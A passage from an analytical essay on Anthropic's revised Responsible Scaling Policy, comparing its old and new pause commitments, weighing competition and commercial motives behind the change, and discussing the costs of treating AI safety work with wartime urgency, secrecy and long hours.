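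| Situation | Anthropic's policy of May 2025 | Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and later updates |
|---|---|---|
| The company can't show that it has the required safeguards | Restrict release and further scaling, with equally strong interim measures as a possible substitute | No general requirement to stop |
| It clearly leads in building a highly capable model | No separate rule | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or no longer has a significant lead |
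| All its close competitors have strong safeguards | No separate rule | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| Any other situation | No separate rule | Free to pause, and would "strongly consider" doing so to improve safety |

Anthropic's old promise always had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Later versions said the company might lower its requirements if a competitor went ahead without similar safeguards. The exception for unusual rivals is now part of the main rule.

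In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change:

- Its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant that it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high.
- Governments had moved slowly on safety and had come to care more about competitiveness.
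- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements by itself. RAND describes the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

The policy puts more weight on competitors. Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". One of its executives told TIME that it didn't make sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

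Many critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the old policy as a commitment to pause if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reports that some observers now consider every AI company's safety promises worthless. He thinks *The Wall Street Journal*'s explanation, competitive pressure, is oversimplified but not wrong.

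Competition probably explains much of the change. Without rivals, Anthropic would still have had trouble telling when a model was dangerous, but it could have waited for better tests without losing much. Competition can't be the whole explanation, though, because the company already had powerful rivals when it made the promise in 2023. The promise had since become harder to keep because Anthropic's models had come closer to the point at which it might have to pause, and the government support it had hoped for hadn't arrived.

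Ordinary commercial interest could also explain the change. A company that makes its money from new models has an incentive to drop a promise that might stop it from releasing them, and the danger of falling behind careless rivals is the most respectable reason it could give. The public documents don't show how much each motive mattered.

Anthropic changed the policy partly because of what it expected competitors to do. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful companies pause while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". The expectation was reasonable, and Anthropic described the situation as a collective action problem rather than a race to win. But another company could use the same forecast to justify dropping its own safeguards, and Anthropic's expectation would then come true.

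A company can sometimes pause on its own, as OpenAI did for a while in September 2026. A brief pause after an alarming incident is much easier than an open-ended one based on ambiguous tests, but OpenAI's pause suggests that competition makes pausing difficult, not impossible.

Anthropic's new promises fit a trust dilemma quite well, since the company offers to be careful if its competitors are. But the conditions are hard to meet. The company needs strong evidence about every competitor that has a highly capable model or will soon have one. With four such competitors and an 80% chance of getting that evidence about each, its chance of getting it about all four is only about 41%. It also has to use a lead for safety only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, and leads among American companies are short. So these promises may rarely require a delay, and a pause will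 usually depend on the company's judgement at the time.

Anthropic had wanted its policy to start a more hopeful kind of race, a "race to the top" in which companies competed to have better safeguards. Within a few months of the policy's publication, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones, and laws in California, New York and the European Union later required companies to publish such plans. Other pressures surely contributed, including public concern about AI. Still, companies can copy each other's caution as well as their haste, which is why critics worry about what companies will learn from the new policy.

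### Safety work at wartime speed

Some people want AI safety work to have the urgency of a war effort. Their best argument is that slow research may come too late to be useful. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to test whether its models could help people make biological weapons, but found that more powerful models are out by the time such studies finish. If models keep improving at this rate, safety researchers who work at an ordinary academic pace will mostly be studying outdated models.

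Urgency can also attract funding, as it did for the Manhattan Project and the Moon landings. But talk of war could just as easily attract funding for more powerful AI, and nobody seems to have measured its effect on safety budgets well. A firm rule can mobilise people without talk of an enemy. Anthropic says its old policy led it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, because it needed them before it could release certain models. This gave employees who wanted a quick launch a reason to help the safety team. Public targets may also help. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had launched the ambitious security research projects it had promised in February.

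The risk of theft is a strong argument for wartime secrecy. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, can run it without its owner's safeguards. Theft could also wipe out a lead that a careful company had planned to use for safety work. Anthropic estimated in an old policy that it would need 5–10% of its employees to work on security. RAND expects that companies will also need help from national security agencies to defend against the best state hackers. That help might protect the models, but it would also make a company look more like a military project to China.

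Secrecy harms safety because it leaves fewer people able to notice mistakes. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to share its complete risk reports with all employees who had ordinary clearance, and noted that they could object if the public version was misleading. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that in July the company changed this to at least 200 employees, with the others receiving a minimally redacted version. The company cited its growth and the high sensitivity of some of the information. The restriction is modest and its connection with competition is uncertain, but fewer people can now compare the public report with the full one.

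The physicist Richard Feynman saw secrecy do greater harm at Los Alamos. The army had forbidden anyone to tell a group of young technicians what their calculations were for. Once Feynman was allowed to tell them they were working on the bomb, they began to invent better methods and to work at night without supervision. He recalled that they had solved three problems in nine months before this, and nine in three months afterward. This is only one man's recollection, and other improvements may have helped. But alignment researchers also need to understand the whole problem to notice what others have missed.

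People at war may also find it harder to disagree with their own side. Critch expected this in any company planning a pivotal act, and Rotblat's silent departure from Los Alamos is a wartime example. Anthropic plans to use AI to search its development records for worrying behaviour by employees as well as by AI systems. This could catch theft but might also make employees nervous about criticising the company. Anthropic lets employees report violations of its policy anonymously and has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns.

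However, companies can discourage criticism without talking about war. Until 2024, OpenAI had agreements under which former employees could have lost valuable shares for criticising it, and a company with no rivals might have wanted similar agreements. Clear rules that protect critics probably matter more than whether managers talk about a war.

Exhaustion is the hardest harm to judge in AI safety, because nobody seems to have measured it. Some evidence comes from British munitions factories in the First World War. The economist John Pencavel studied their records and found that people who worked 70 hours a week produced little more than those who worked 56. Research is different from filling shells, but tired researchers probably miss more subtle mistakes. A sprint makes more sense when people know roughly how long it will last, and AI researchers' estimates of that differ by decades.
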